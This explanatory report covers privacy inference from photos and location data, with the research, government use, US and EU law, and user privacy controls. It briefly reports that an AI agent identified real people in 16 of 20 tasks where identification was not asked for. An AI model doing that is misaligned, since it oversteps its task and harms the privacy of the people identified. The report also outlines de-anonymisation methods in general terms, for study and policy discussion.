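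Critics argued that people would stop being unique in larger location datasets. One of them, El Emam, estimated that only about 1% would be unique among roughly 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this objection on records from a million people. Three location points were enough to single out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. Their model predicts that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

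They also proved that, if people's movements are independent, uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows. Extending a straight line from the last measured stretch therefore gives a minimum uniqueness. For 60 million people, this is 22% with four points and 87% with five. The 93% is a model's prediction, so the evidence for four points is much less certain at that scale than in the original study.

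Someone who wants to put a name to a unique phone record has to know where a named person was at those times, and check-ins and geotagged posts can supply this. However, people choose when to post, often from popular places at busy hours, so four posts may be less likely to single out one person than four random points. The phone dataset must also have recorded the person when they posted.

Home and work addresses are especially useful for this kind of matching. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a finding by Zang and colleagues that these two addresses could identify up to 35% of a network's users. According to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, the third most visited place is often a school or shopping mall. Knowing it would narrow the possible matches further.

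A photo can sometimes link a person to a record in another dataset. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how paparazzi pictures on social media often showed the ID of a celebrity's taxi. Anyone could use that ID to look for the journey in a published set of New York taxi records whose IDs had been poorly anonymised.

### Linking accounts and inferring friendships

People's writing can link their accounts on different platforms. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a summary of each account. The agent correctly identified 226 people, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for 86. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

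In a larger matching test, the system linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older method. It matched only 2.8% of Reddit users across film communities, which was a harder task. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles and so weren't trying to hide, which means the first result probably overstates the risk to people who are.

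Every account in these tests also had a true match. At 45.1% recall and 99% precision, the system would produce 451 correct matches and about five wrong ones for 1,000 such accounts. If only ten of the 1,000 had a match, and the system made wrong guesses at the same rate, it would produce about five correct matches and five wrong ones.

An AI agent may identify someone without being asked to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases where the task had a harmless purpose.

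Location data can also reveal friendships, as work cited by Farzanehfar and colleagues shows. The simplest approach is to count how often two people are in the same place at the same time, giving more weight to quiet places and unusual hours. Two people who are in the same village restaurant on three Saturday nights are more likely to have spoken to each other than two people at a busy station at 8 a.m.

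Most pairs of people are strangers, so false matches are a serious problem. Suppose Ana has 50 friends among 100,000 users in her city. If 20% of her friends and 0.1% of everyone else were in the same place as her twice in a month, the software would list ten friends and 100 strangers. Counting only evenings at small venues might reduce these shares to 10% and 0.001%. The software would then list five friends and one stranger, but miss the other 45 friends.

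### How one error spreads

Suppose the woman in the paper crown in Ana's post was Ana's aunt, and Rosa was taking the picture. The software then attaches Rosa's name to the aunt's face, records the hospital visits as Rosa's, and adds every later picture of the aunt to Rosa's record. If the aunt poses outside her new flat with her husband, the software lists the flat as Rosa's home and the man as Rosa's husband and Ana's father. These errors all come from one wrong match, which also leaves the aunt out of the profile.

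Even without such a cascade, small errors accumulate. The conclusion about Rosa depends on four inferences: from the cake to the lunch, from the lunch to the café, from the café to the hospital, and from the visits to a course of treatment. If each is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right 66% of the time. If each is right 80% of the time, all four are right only 41% of the time.

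More pictures may not correct the mistake. Ten more photos of the aunt would make the record look better supported, because the software would count each one as another picture of Rosa. A photo of Rosa herself with her name on it could expose the error, but only if the software compared it with the earlier match.

Yan and colleagues found the same kinds of mistake when they examined 50 of PAL-TRACE's errors. In 31, a face had no name or the wrong one. In nine, the system had treated one person's nickname and full name as two different people. In two, it had inferred a relationship just because people kept appearing together. The system had assigned high confidence to 20 of the 50 errors.

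Keeping the names and faces fixed prevents later steps from changing a correct match. When later steps could change the matches, the score on hard cases fell from 0.27 to 0.23. But the same rule also keeps a wrong match in place, and everything the system later infers from that match will be wrong too.

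## Who uses these inferences and what the law allows

US government agencies have bought software that draws conclusions from people's posts, but public records show more about the purchases than about what the agencies learned from the software. Advertisers have tested personality targeting in field trials, but they inferred personality from the pages people liked rather than from their photos, and the gains were tiny in absolute terms. At least one stalker has used a victim's pictures to find her. The evidence that scammers do the same comes from demonstrations by security companies. EU data-protection law covers a location inferred from a public photo of an identifiable person. Most US rules on location deal with data from phones and probably don't apply to such inferences.

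### Immigration agencies and police

In May 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked contractors to monitor nine platforms in real time, including Instagram, Flickr and Snapchat, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). The contractor had to summarise negative references to ICE every day and track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. A Virginia firm, Amivero, won the order in September 2025. The order is worth up to $8.19 million over three years, and ICE has committed $3.4 million so far. YAC News is a little-known outlet, and its account relies largely on contract data and investigations by the Christian Science Monitor, the Wall Street Journal and the University of California, Berkeley.

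There is some evidence that the contractors prepare daily reports and dossiers on people they flag, with a name, location, workplace and Social Security number where they can find them. But this doesn't show that they infer the locations from posts, since they could take an address from another database. MATR's *UC Berkeley uncovers ICE’s plans to surveil social media in real time* (2026), a short repost, adds that ICE wanted contractors to produce psychological profiles and find users' exact locations, but gives no example of a contractor doing either.

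The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, denies suppressing free speech or conducting mass surveillance, and says it investigates threats against officers. It cites an 8,000% increase in death threats but withheld the annual count when asked, so the rise could be from 1 threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer with several clients who were investigated for what they wrote online, said the cases she knew of involved rude remarks about ICE that were nowhere near a true threat.

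The practice is older than the current administration. The Intercept found that a later ICE solicitation was nearly identical to a 2020 one that led to a $5.5 million contract with the defence contractor Barbaricum.

ICE has bought other tools too. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reports a five-year purchase of licences for Zignal Labs, a monitoring platform. Its pamphlet highlights the platform's ability to capture geolocated images and videos, according to The Verge's *ICE is building a social media panopticon*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026) describes two more products, Tangles and Webloc. The table separates what the sellers offer from what the public record shows.

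| Product | What it offers | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zignal | Capture of geolocated images and videos | ICE bought licences for $5.7 million |
| Tangles | Face detection and identification, sentiment analysis of posts, watch lists | ICE bought it together with Webloc for $2 million |
| Webloc | A list of phones that were in an area, and where else they went | ICE bought it together with Tangles |
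| Raven | A specific house from one indoor photo | The maker offers it to police and says it works |

None of these accounts describes ICE using the product to work out where a photo was taken. "Geolocated" may only mean that the images came with coordinates. For Raven, Cox reports the company's own claim.

DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists a tool that the US border agency uses to analyse social media for security threats and reasons to refuse entry. An officer reviews the output, which is not the sole basis for any decision. The inventory gives no error rate for the tool, which is likely to flag more people wrongly than correctly when few travellers pose a threat.

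The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that US federal agencies may keep on how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, but it has an exception for authorised law enforcement activity. ICE describes its monitoring of social media as protection against threats, so a dispute under this law would probably depend on whether that description fits the posts it collects.

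The other rule is the First Amendment. Three labour unions have sued over the monitoring of noncitizens' posts. In October 2026, a federal district court refused to dismiss the case, according to *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026), written for the digital-rights group that represents the unions. The court did not decide whether the monitoring is unlawful.

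### Location records and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026) that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location records from a technology company, even if the records cover only two hours.

The case began with a 2019 robbery at a credit union in Virginia. Police obtained a warrant that made Google hand over data on phones that had been within 150 m of the credit union. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 m. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining this data was a search, and the Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

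The government argued that Okello Chatrie, the man convicted of the robbery, had given up his privacy by letting Google store the data. The majority replied that location records are "not truly shared" in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see or use them. The majority also listed photographs among the things that users reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers, so this reasoning should help people who keep private photo albums online. It protects public posts much less, because the people who post them want others to see them.

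One argument for requiring a warrant is that someone who posts a selfie has shared the picture but not the address that software works out from it, and that a thousand public pictures may reveal a routine no single viewer would notice. In 2021, a federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning about aerial cameras over Baltimore. It held that police conducted a search when they used the footage to follow people's outdoor movements over several days, even though anyone could have seen each movement. The Supreme Court has not extended that idea to public posts, so for now police can probably run location software on a public photo without a warrant.

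The law is less clear when agencies buy data. In *Chatrie*, police demanded the records from Google, whereas ICE paid for Webloc and can query it without a warrant. If the Constitution protects location records because of how much they reveal, paying for them should make no difference. If it only restricts what the government can force a company to hand over, a purchase may be lawful. The question will matter more if agencies buy more of this data. In January 2026, ICE asked advertising-technology companies how their data could support investigations, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*.

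### Personality in advertising and politics

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field trials of personality targeting, in which Facebook advertisements reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers chose the audiences using pages whose followers tended to score high or low on extraversion or openness in questionnaires. Advertisements that matched the audience's trait got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than those that didn't.

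The effect is small in absolute terms. The largest trial, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, a 50% advantage means about 15 purchases per 100,000 people instead of 10. This could still be profitable for a retailer that reaches millions of people cheaply, but it is far from controlling anyone's choices.

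Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) questioned whether matching caused even this difference. Facebook's software tries to show each advertisement to the people in the chosen audience who are most likely to respond, rather than to a random sample, so two versions may reach different kinds of people. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but the trials cannot rule it out because they did not assign people to the advertisements at random.

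We can also learn little about photos from the trials, because the researchers did not use any. Judging by the correlations in the section on pictures, someone using a profile picture would place only about 55% of people in the correct half of a trait scale. Targeting by photo would therefore probably work less well than targeting by likes.

The standard political example is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app and worked for US campaigns in 2016. The data collection is well documented, and in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the company had deceived the app's users. The evidence that it changed votes is very weak. In 2020, the UK's data-protection regulator concluded that the company had mostly used common methods and that the company's own staff doubted the accuracy of those methods.

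Experiments on political persuasion also give reason for caution. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to 8,587 people's characteristics were no more persuasive than its untailored messages. But Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the wording matched their personality. That study measured ratings rather than votes, and none of the three tested personality inferred from photos.

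EU law is fairly strict about using personal data to target advertisements. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, to target advertisements. Since October 2025, a separate regulation has limited the use of personal data to target political advertisements online. The advertiser must have collected the data from the person and have their explicit consent to use it for this purpose. A campaign therefore can't lawfully buy personality profiles built from scraped public posts and use them to target voters. The US has no equivalent federal law.

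### Stalkers and scammers

In 2019, a man traced the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka from a reflection in her eyes and attacked her near her home. According to press reports at the time, he told police that he had compared the reflection with street images and studied the videos she posted from her flat. The case is good evidence that public pictures can lead to violence, but he did the work himself, without AI. Luo and colleagues' tests on reflections showed that software still has difficulty with such pictures.

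Stalking laws generally punish what a person does with a location rather than inferring it. The US federal law, for example, applies only to a course of conduct with intent to harm, harass, intimidate or keep watch on someone. EU data-protection law exempts purely personal activity, so it may not cover a stalker who acts alone, though criminal law still applies. The exemption does not cover a company that sells the stalker a location service.

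The claim that scammers use photo location rests mainly on research by companies that sell protection from scams. McAfee's *AI Can Find Your Location 91% of the Time*, published on 1 July 2026, used 21,236 travel photos from public image sets to test two models that anyone can run on their own computer. Given no metadata, Google's Gemma3 27B named the correct city and country for 87% of the photos, and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 30B did so for 91%.

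These figures are far above the 27% of cities that OpenAI's o3, a more capable model, identified correctly in Zhang and colleagues' Flickr photos. McAfee's photos were therefore probably much easier, and McAfee found that landmarks and popular tourist destinations raised accuracy. Some of the photos may also have been in the models' training data. McAfee separately tested 102 photos that volunteers had never posted, which would avoid this problem, but published no accuracy figure for them. Accuracy fell when employees tried their own travel pictures in public chatbots, but McAfee does not report by how much.

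News coverage has made the result even less clear. In ABC7 Chicago's *AI scammers may use vacation photos to expose travelers' locations, experts warn* (2026), McAfee's chief technology officer described the 91% as the share of images that contained "some clue" to the location, which is a much weaker claim than naming the city.

McAfee argues that a scammer could use the city to write a convincing message, such as a bank alert about a payment made there. This is plausible, and the city alone would be enough. Huq and Sancho, in *From Holiday Snap to Custom Scam in 30 Minutes*, make a similar argument for Trend Micro, another security company. But McAfee documents no scam in which the sender located the victim from a photo. Its survey found that more than a third of Americans had encountered a travel-related cyberthreat, a category that does not depend on photos. A scammer may not need the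 software, since 22% of respondents said they share their travel plans in real time.

Fraud is illegal whether or not the message names the right city, so the main difficulty in stopping these scams is finding the sender.

### Inferred facts under EU data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including information that person has made public. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including health, behaviour, location and movements. The law therefore covers estimates of where a known user took a photo or how extraverted the user is, even when they are wrong.

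Companies can still make some of these inferences legally, but they need a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. They must normally tell people that they hold their data, even if they got it from someone else, and must stop using it for direct marketing if the person objects. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the rejection of a credit application.

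Regulators have applied the GDPR to public photos. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from pictures scraped off the internet. Clearview, an American company, maintained that it was not subject to the GDPR, which shows how hard such a fine can be to enforce.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this category includes data that reveal such facts only indirectly. The head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania had objected to a law that required officials' declarations of interests to appear online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so a reader could infer an official's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing the partner's name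 counted as processing sensitive data.

In 2023, the Court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In the imaginary example of Ana's café pictures, software concluded that her mother Rosa was having hospital treatment. A company that recorded this conclusion would be processing health data about Rosa, even if she was only a volunteer at the hospital.

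The company could not easily argue that the information was already public. The GDPR relaxes its ban on processing sensitive data that the person has "manifestly made public", but Rosa posted nothing. Ana posted only pictures of food and coffee, not a statement about her mother's health.

Courts have not settled how strong the link between a location and a sensitive fact must be for the strict rules on sensitive data to apply. Almost any place could suggest something about a person, and a photo taken outside a mosque may show a worshipper, a tourist or someone waiting for a bus. If every such photo counted as religious data, ordinary photo hosting would be nearly impossible to run lawfully. The safer reading is that the strict rules apply at least when someone uses software to infer the sensitive fact. The list of sensitive data does not include Big Five traits, but an estimate of depression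 is health data.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data for organisations that have no reasonable means of identifying the person. The GDPR would still cover a company that analyses the photos of a named account.

Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which allows police to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

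### The ban on predicting crime from personality

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on a person's traits and characteristics to assess or predict the risk that the person will commit a crime. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, breaking it has carried fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems but left this ban in place.

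The rule that Oatley and colleagues proposed for detecting "psychopathy" is close to what the ban describes. Police would break the law if they used it to predict who would offend based only on personality scores. They would also break the law if they used a detector that predicted crime based only on changes in someone's routine.

The ban applies to systems that rely solely on profiling. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. Police could therefore use photo location to check whether a suspect was near the scene. Critics worry that an agency could add one minor fact to a profile and argue that it no longer relied on profiling alone. A strict court could reject this argument, but the boundary will remain unclear until judges rule on such a case.

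The ban also does not cover AI systems that locate people without predicting a crime, for example by finding someone's home from a public photo, although the GDPR or the police directive may still apply.

### State privacy laws and the Federal Trade Commission

California's privacy law treats precise geolocation as sensitive and lets people limit how businesses use it. The definition covers data "derived from a device" and used to locate someone within 1,850 feet (564 m). A phone's GPS record clearly qualifies, but a location that a model infers from a photo's content might not. One could argue that it does, since the phone that took the photo is also a device.

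The law also exempts information that people have made available to the general public. But in 2022, California's attorney general advised that a business's inferences about a consumer can be personal information even if they come from public sources. A guess at where someone lives may therefore count as ordinary personal information, which that person has a right to see and delete, but not as precise geolocation.

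Most other states with such laws use a radius of 1,750 feet (533 m). Oregon banned the sale of precise location data from January 2026, and Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data, including precise location. These laws also exclude public information, and none has a clear rule on locations inferred from public photos.

Washington State's health privacy law comes closest to covering these inferences. It applies to health information that a company derives or infers from other data, including by machine learning, and it lets individuals sue. A company that concluded from someone's photos that they had visited a clinic could fall under it. The photos themselves may be exempt as public information, so a court would have to decide whether the exemption also covers what the company inferred from them.

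The FTC has no general privacy law to enforce, and relies mainly on a law against unfair and deceptive practices. It has used this law against location brokers such as X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. It objected to Gravy Analytics selling phone locations without proper consent, and also to it selling characteristics inferred from those locations, such as religious views and health decisions. The order, which became final in January 2025, restricts the company's use of data about sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

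These orders bind only the companies they name, and the cases concerned data collected from phones. The FTC could use the same reasoning against a company that sold addresses inferred from photos. The agency would have to show substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid, and the company would probably reply that people could have avoided the harm by not posting.

### Missing children and other lawful searches

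Investigators looking for an abused or missing child sometimes have little more than a picture to work from. Since 2017, Europol, the EU's police agency, has published pictures of objects cropped from the backgrounds of abuse images and asked the public where the objects come from. The tips have helped to identify victims. In the US, a project called TraffickCam collects travellers' photos of hotel rooms so that investigators can match them with pictures of trafficking victims. AI that analyses a scene could do some of this work faster, and without showing the material to more people.

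These searches start from evidence of a serious crime and concern one picture, so they avoid much of the base-rate problem that arises when software scans everyone's posts. A wrong match can still send police to the wrong home. The law can permit such work, including in emergencies. The US Supreme Court noted that its ruling does not call into question warrantless searches when the need is urgent enough.

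Privacy International accepts that working out where photos were taken can have benefits, such as in investigative journalism, but warns of covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and a chilling effect on speech and protest. The chilling effect does not depend on the software being accurate, because someone who thinks a picture from a march could lead police to their home may decide not to go.

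Civil-liberties groups also fear that agencies will extend a tool to new purposes once they have it. The ICE office that ran the Amivero contract, for example, exists to investigate misconduct by the agency's own employees, but YAC News reports that its agents have tracked critics to their homes, a hotel and a polling station. According to ICE's privacy document, people can avoid collection only if they stop posting or restrict who sees their posts. That puts the burden on the person posting, who may not control what friends publish.

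Supporters of police use reply that a warrant requirement can separate rescues from speculative searches. It would help, but the warrant in *Chatrie* shows that how much it helps depends on the warrant's terms. Justice Jackson pointed out that officers first sought further data on all 19 phones near the credit union, and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. For three of those nine, the records showed trips to or from sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital.

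## Consent and control over who sees a post

Sharing controls let people choose who sees a post, but not what those viewers or the platform infer from it. The controls still help against particular inferences, and a check-in with a vaguer place name often serves its purpose nearly as well as one with an exact name. People who appear in someone else's picture have the least control. Researchers have proposed ways to give them a say since at least 2009, but on the large platforms the person posting still decides who sees the picture.

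### What people agree to

In the imaginary example of Ana and her mother Rosa, Ana first posted a photo of a coffee on a green tray on 12 May. She couldn't have agreed then to the conclusion that Rosa was having hospital treatment, because it depended on pictures she hadn't taken yet. Rosa hadn't agreed to anything. A conclusion may also depend on software that didn't exist when the photo was posted. For example, someone who posted a street scene in 2015 could not have known that a chatbot would later be able to locate it.

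A platform could ask for permission in advance, as the law sometimes requires. But users would learn almost nothing from a general request to "draw conclusions from your photos", and a list of every possible conclusion would be too long to read.

Companies also find new uses for pictures that are already public. In summer 2026, Meta's Muse Image let anyone generate pictures of a person by mentioning their public Instagram account in a prompt. Meta included public accounts by default and did not notify the people pictured (The News International, *Your public Instagram photos are now AI fodder by default*, 2026). After an outcry, Meta had withdrawn the feature from Instagram by 13 July (Diaz, *Meta pulls the plug on Muse Image following Instagram uproar*, 2026). The feature generated pictures of people rather than inferring things about them, but the consent problem is the same, because people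 had made their accounts public before the feature existed.

People also misjudge what a picture reveals. In *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz showed 50 people groups of images, with each group representing a private attribute, and asked how comfortable they would be sharing such pictures of themselves. They then asked the same people how much revealing each attribute would violate their privacy. The answers matched for passports and credit cards, but people underestimated the risk in everyday scenes such as family photos and cars with legible licence plates. The images showed strangers and the two questions used different scales, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

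In a separate survey of 305 people, most ranked the attributes in a similar order, but a minority were especially sensitive about their politics, religion or sexual orientation. A default setting that suits most users will therefore expose some of this minority.

### What people expect and fear

In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, most of them students, about what AI models could infer from their social media videos. The participants discussed short scenarios and recalled videos they had posted, so their answers reflect beliefs and past experiences rather than a test of the software.

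Fourteen participants expected models to infer location, and 13 expected them to infer age or gender. Only seven mentioned income, and only five mentioned occupation. Tests have found roughly the same order of difficulty. One participant was "dumbfounded" when a model identified their street from a photo of a pigeon, while another had seen a model get the province right but the city wrong.

Eight people feared that someone could identify them and then harass or stalk them. Seven feared that companies or scammers would exploit the information, and six feared constant surveillance. One worried that software might draw wrong conclusions. For example, it might classify someone who posted a video filmed near Batu Caves, a religious site in Malaysia, as a local with a particular religion, and then recommend content on that basis.

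Ten participants limited what they filmed or posted, and seven edited their videos or pictures, usually by blurring something. One pointed out that hiding details throughout a several-minute video is much harder than covering part of a photo. Four doubted that such measures would work against advanced AI, and two valued them partly for psychological comfort. Ten wanted platforms or editing apps to find risky details for them.

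Zhang and colleagues propose that platforms ask for separate consent to each class of inference. This would suit the participant who didn't mind a company classing them as a running enthusiast but objected to marketing calls. It would be more meaningful than a blanket agreement, but it would bind only the platform, so a stranger who can see a video could still run any model on it.

### What each control blocks

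| Control | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audience list | Any inference by strangers | Inference by approved viewers and the platform |
| Location sharing off | Reading a person's position directly | Estimating it from pictures, captions or friends' posts |
| Expiry | Collecting years of old posts | Saving posts while they are visible |
| Delayed posting | Finding someone who is still there | Finding their home and regular places |
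| Coarser place name | Reading the exact venue from the tag | Recognising the venue in the picture |
| Warning before posting | Revealing a detail by oversight | Conclusions that depend on other posts |

An audience list is the most effective of these measures against strangers because it hides the posts they would need to analyse. It doesn't protect against an ex-partner or colleague who is still on the list, and any approved viewer can pass on a copy.

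How much privacy expiring posts provide depends on how often someone looks. If posts disappear after 24 hours, a person who looks once a week sees about one in seven, but a program that checks every few hours can save them all.

Delayed posting hides where someone is now, but a constant delay leaves their routine visible. If Ana had posted every café picture two days late, the two-week intervals that suggested a course of treatment would have been the same. So would the order of her visits, and a model could still learn from it where she tends to go next. Varying the delay would disguise the intervals better, but it would not make a picture of her front door any less revealing.

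### When a vaguer place is enough

Whether people would accept coarser place names depends on why they check in. In *Predicting Users’ Motivations behind Location Check-Ins*, Bilogrevic, Huguenin and colleagues (2015) surveyed 77 Foursquare users, nearly all in the US, on 45 of their past check-ins each. The most common purpose was to tell people what they were doing (22%), followed by keeping a record of places (17%), appearing cool or interesting (13%) and sharing a mood (12%). Telling people where they were accounted for only 9%, and inviting others to join for 3%.

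The researchers then showed each person vaguer versions of the same check-ins and asked how well each would serve the check-in's original purpose, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (perfectly). The table shows their example of a check-in at a named hotel in Chicago, with the results across all check-ins. The last two rows are calculated from the relative changes the researchers reported.

| Vaguer version | Serves the purpose perfectly (%) | Not at all (%) |
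|---|---|---|
| "At a hotel, on Dearborn St." | 38 | 21 |
| "At a hotel, in Chicago" | 24 | 26 |
| "At a travel & transport place, on Dearborn St." | 19 | 36 |

Making the category vaguer reduced a check-in's usefulness more than replacing the street with the city did. The difference was largest when people wanted to share an activity. For those check-ins, a vaguer category raised the proportion that no longer served the purpose at all from 19% to 40%, while a vaguer location raised it only to 21%. Someone who wants friends to join them at a restaurant in Hawaii has to give the address. "Restaurant in Hawaii" is enough to show that they are enjoying a holiday, and a check-in made only as a personal record needs no audience.

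These results support a default that keeps the venue's category and replaces the street with the city. This would make a person's regular venues much harder to identify, but "at a clinic, in Chicago" would still reveal a medical visit, and software could still count how often someone goes to gyms or bars. Keeping the street and dropping only the venue's name gives little protection if the street has just one hotel.

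Bilogrevic and colleagues also built a model that predicts how well a vaguer check-in would serve its purpose, with an average error of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. They conclude that more than 60% of check-ins could use at least one of the vaguer versions without significant harm to their purpose. Participants rated hypothetical changes to check-ins up to two years old, so they might accept less vagueness in a live app.

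To choose the right version automatically, the software has to infer why the person is checking in. It got this right 43% of the time, compared with 22% for always guessing the most common purpose. A protective tool like this makes a new inference about the user, which is a good reason to run it on the user's own phone.

### Warnings that show what a photo reveals

A warning can show people what a post would reveal while they can still change it. In *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs* (2025), Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues gave 19 people an iPhone app that highlighted text in their photos and used GPT-4 to guess where each photo was taken. They could then blur, crop or cover the revealing parts and check the photo again. If the app recognised a landmark, it showed advice to post only after leaving the area.

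Over two weeks, the app checked 682 photos and flagged 54.7% of them. About half of the flagged photos contained text but no recognisable place, 21.4% contained a recognisable place but no text, and 27.1% contained both. Some of the text probably had nothing to do with location, so 54.7% is the share of photos with something to check rather than the share that software could locate.

Fourteen participants were surprised by what the app could detect. One had uploaded a picture of a lecture hall with a tiny university emblem in the corner, and the app named the university. Another learned that a phone company's name at the top of a screenshot can reveal which country the user is in.

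Ten participants said they intended to change how they took or shared photos, and seven said they would think again before posting. But three felt safe enough with the app to share more than before, which could reduce the benefit if the app missed something. The researchers did not track what anyone posted afterwards, so it is not known whether participants' behaviour changed.

Participants disagreed about how often warnings should appear. One wanted them repeated, while another said too many could be "numbing" and that they might ignore a low-risk warning about the layout of a home. Three were happy to name a city or country but not an exact place. The app sent each photo to OpenAI for analysis. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model running on the phone or the researchers' own equipment would fit the purpose better.

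A warning about one photo doesn't cover conclusions that depend on several. The online demonstration Apply Magic Sauce comes closer because it predicts users' personality and other traits from an archive of their own posts and likes, though it does not analyse photos. A similar tool for photos might have shown Ana the conclusion about Rosa before Ana posted the hospital napkin, but it would have had to analyse Ana's whole account first.

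### Current settings on Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook

Meta's *New Instagram Features to Help You Connect* (2025) describes the controls for the Instagram map. Location sharing is off unless the user opts in. Users who opt in can share their last active location with followers they follow back, their Close Friends list or selected friends, and can turn sharing off in particular places or for particular people. The location updates only when they open the app or return to it, but someone who opens Instagram ten times a day could still reveal their home, workplace and usual hours to the people they share with within a few weeks.

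Posts, reels and stories with a location tag can appear on Instagram's map for 24 hours, even if the user's location sharing is off. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says people are confused about how the Instagram map works* therefore advises worried users to share their location with "no one" and leave out location tags.

Tracy Chou, founder of the online safety service Block Party, also argues that the menus are confusing enough to make users share more than they planned, according to InternetUA's *Instagram Map розкриває геолокацію* (2026). In the same article, Instagram says it keeps the location data for three days and does not use it to target advertisements. *Safety, Privacy, and Instagram’s Location Sharing Features* (2025) warns survivors of domestic violence and stalking about significant risks. An audience list is a weak defence for them if the abuser is on it or can pressure them to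 share.

Snap Map shows friends where a Snapchat user is. Snapchat's owner, Snap, says users appear only after they have opened the map, let the app use their phone's location and chosen to share it, and that only mutual friends can see them. They disappear after 24 hours without opening the app, or sooner if they turn on Ghost Mode. Neither rule necessarily applies to live location, which has a separate setting. Someone who turns on Ghost Mode to avoid an ex-partner will stay visible if they are still sharing their live location with that person.

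Pictures that users submit to Snap Map are public and can stay visible for years. Users can remove their names from these pictures, but Snap warns that a picture of the Eiffel Tower shows that the user was nearby. Onofreiasa (2026) reports in *Perché ci piace così tanto condividere la nostra posizione in tempo reale?* that the company is also testing a feature that shows whether people a user follows have recently visited or recommended a place.

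Facebook's camera-roll suggestions feature picks photos and videos that people have not posted from their phones and proposes edits and collages. In the EU and UK, where the feature arrived in April 2026, users must opt in, can turn it off at any time and are the only ones who see the suggestions, according to Meta's *Now Rolling Out* (2026). PPC Land's *Facebook introduces AI powered photo suggestions and automatic collages* adds that Meta does not use the pictures to target advertisements, and that it does not train its AI on them unless the user edits them with AI tools or shares them.

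How much the app uploads is less clear. N.C. Cooperative Extension's *Is Facebook Scanning Your Camera Roll?* (2026), a university advice page, says opting in uploads everything on the device. PPC Land reports that the opt-in screen lists criteria for selecting content, so the upload may be narrower. Either way, Meta's software has to analyse unposted pictures to make the suggestions, and the friends and children in them have not opted in.

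### Giving everyone in the picture a say

Facebook and Instagram let people review tags before a tagged post appears on their own profile, but rejecting the tag does not take the post down. Multi-party consent would give the people shown or named in a post a say in whether and how the poster shares it.

The strictest consent rule requires approval from everyone in a picture. If each person approves 90% of requests, independently of the others, a picture that needs five approvals will be posted 59% of the time, and one that needs ten will be posted 35% of the time. A police officer could also use the rule to block a picture of their own misconduct. Exceptions for journalism and evidence would help, but someone would have to decide when they apply.

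*Face/Off* (Ilia, Polakis and colleagues, 2015) presents a less drastic system, in which each person chooses who may see their face and everyone else sees the picture with that face blurred. In the paper's user study, this prevented people from identifying their contacts in 87% of the restricted photos. In the other 13%, clothes, hair or companions may have revealed who the person was. Blurring would be most effective at stopping software from matching faces across posts, but it would not hide where the photo was taken, and the platform would still have the original.

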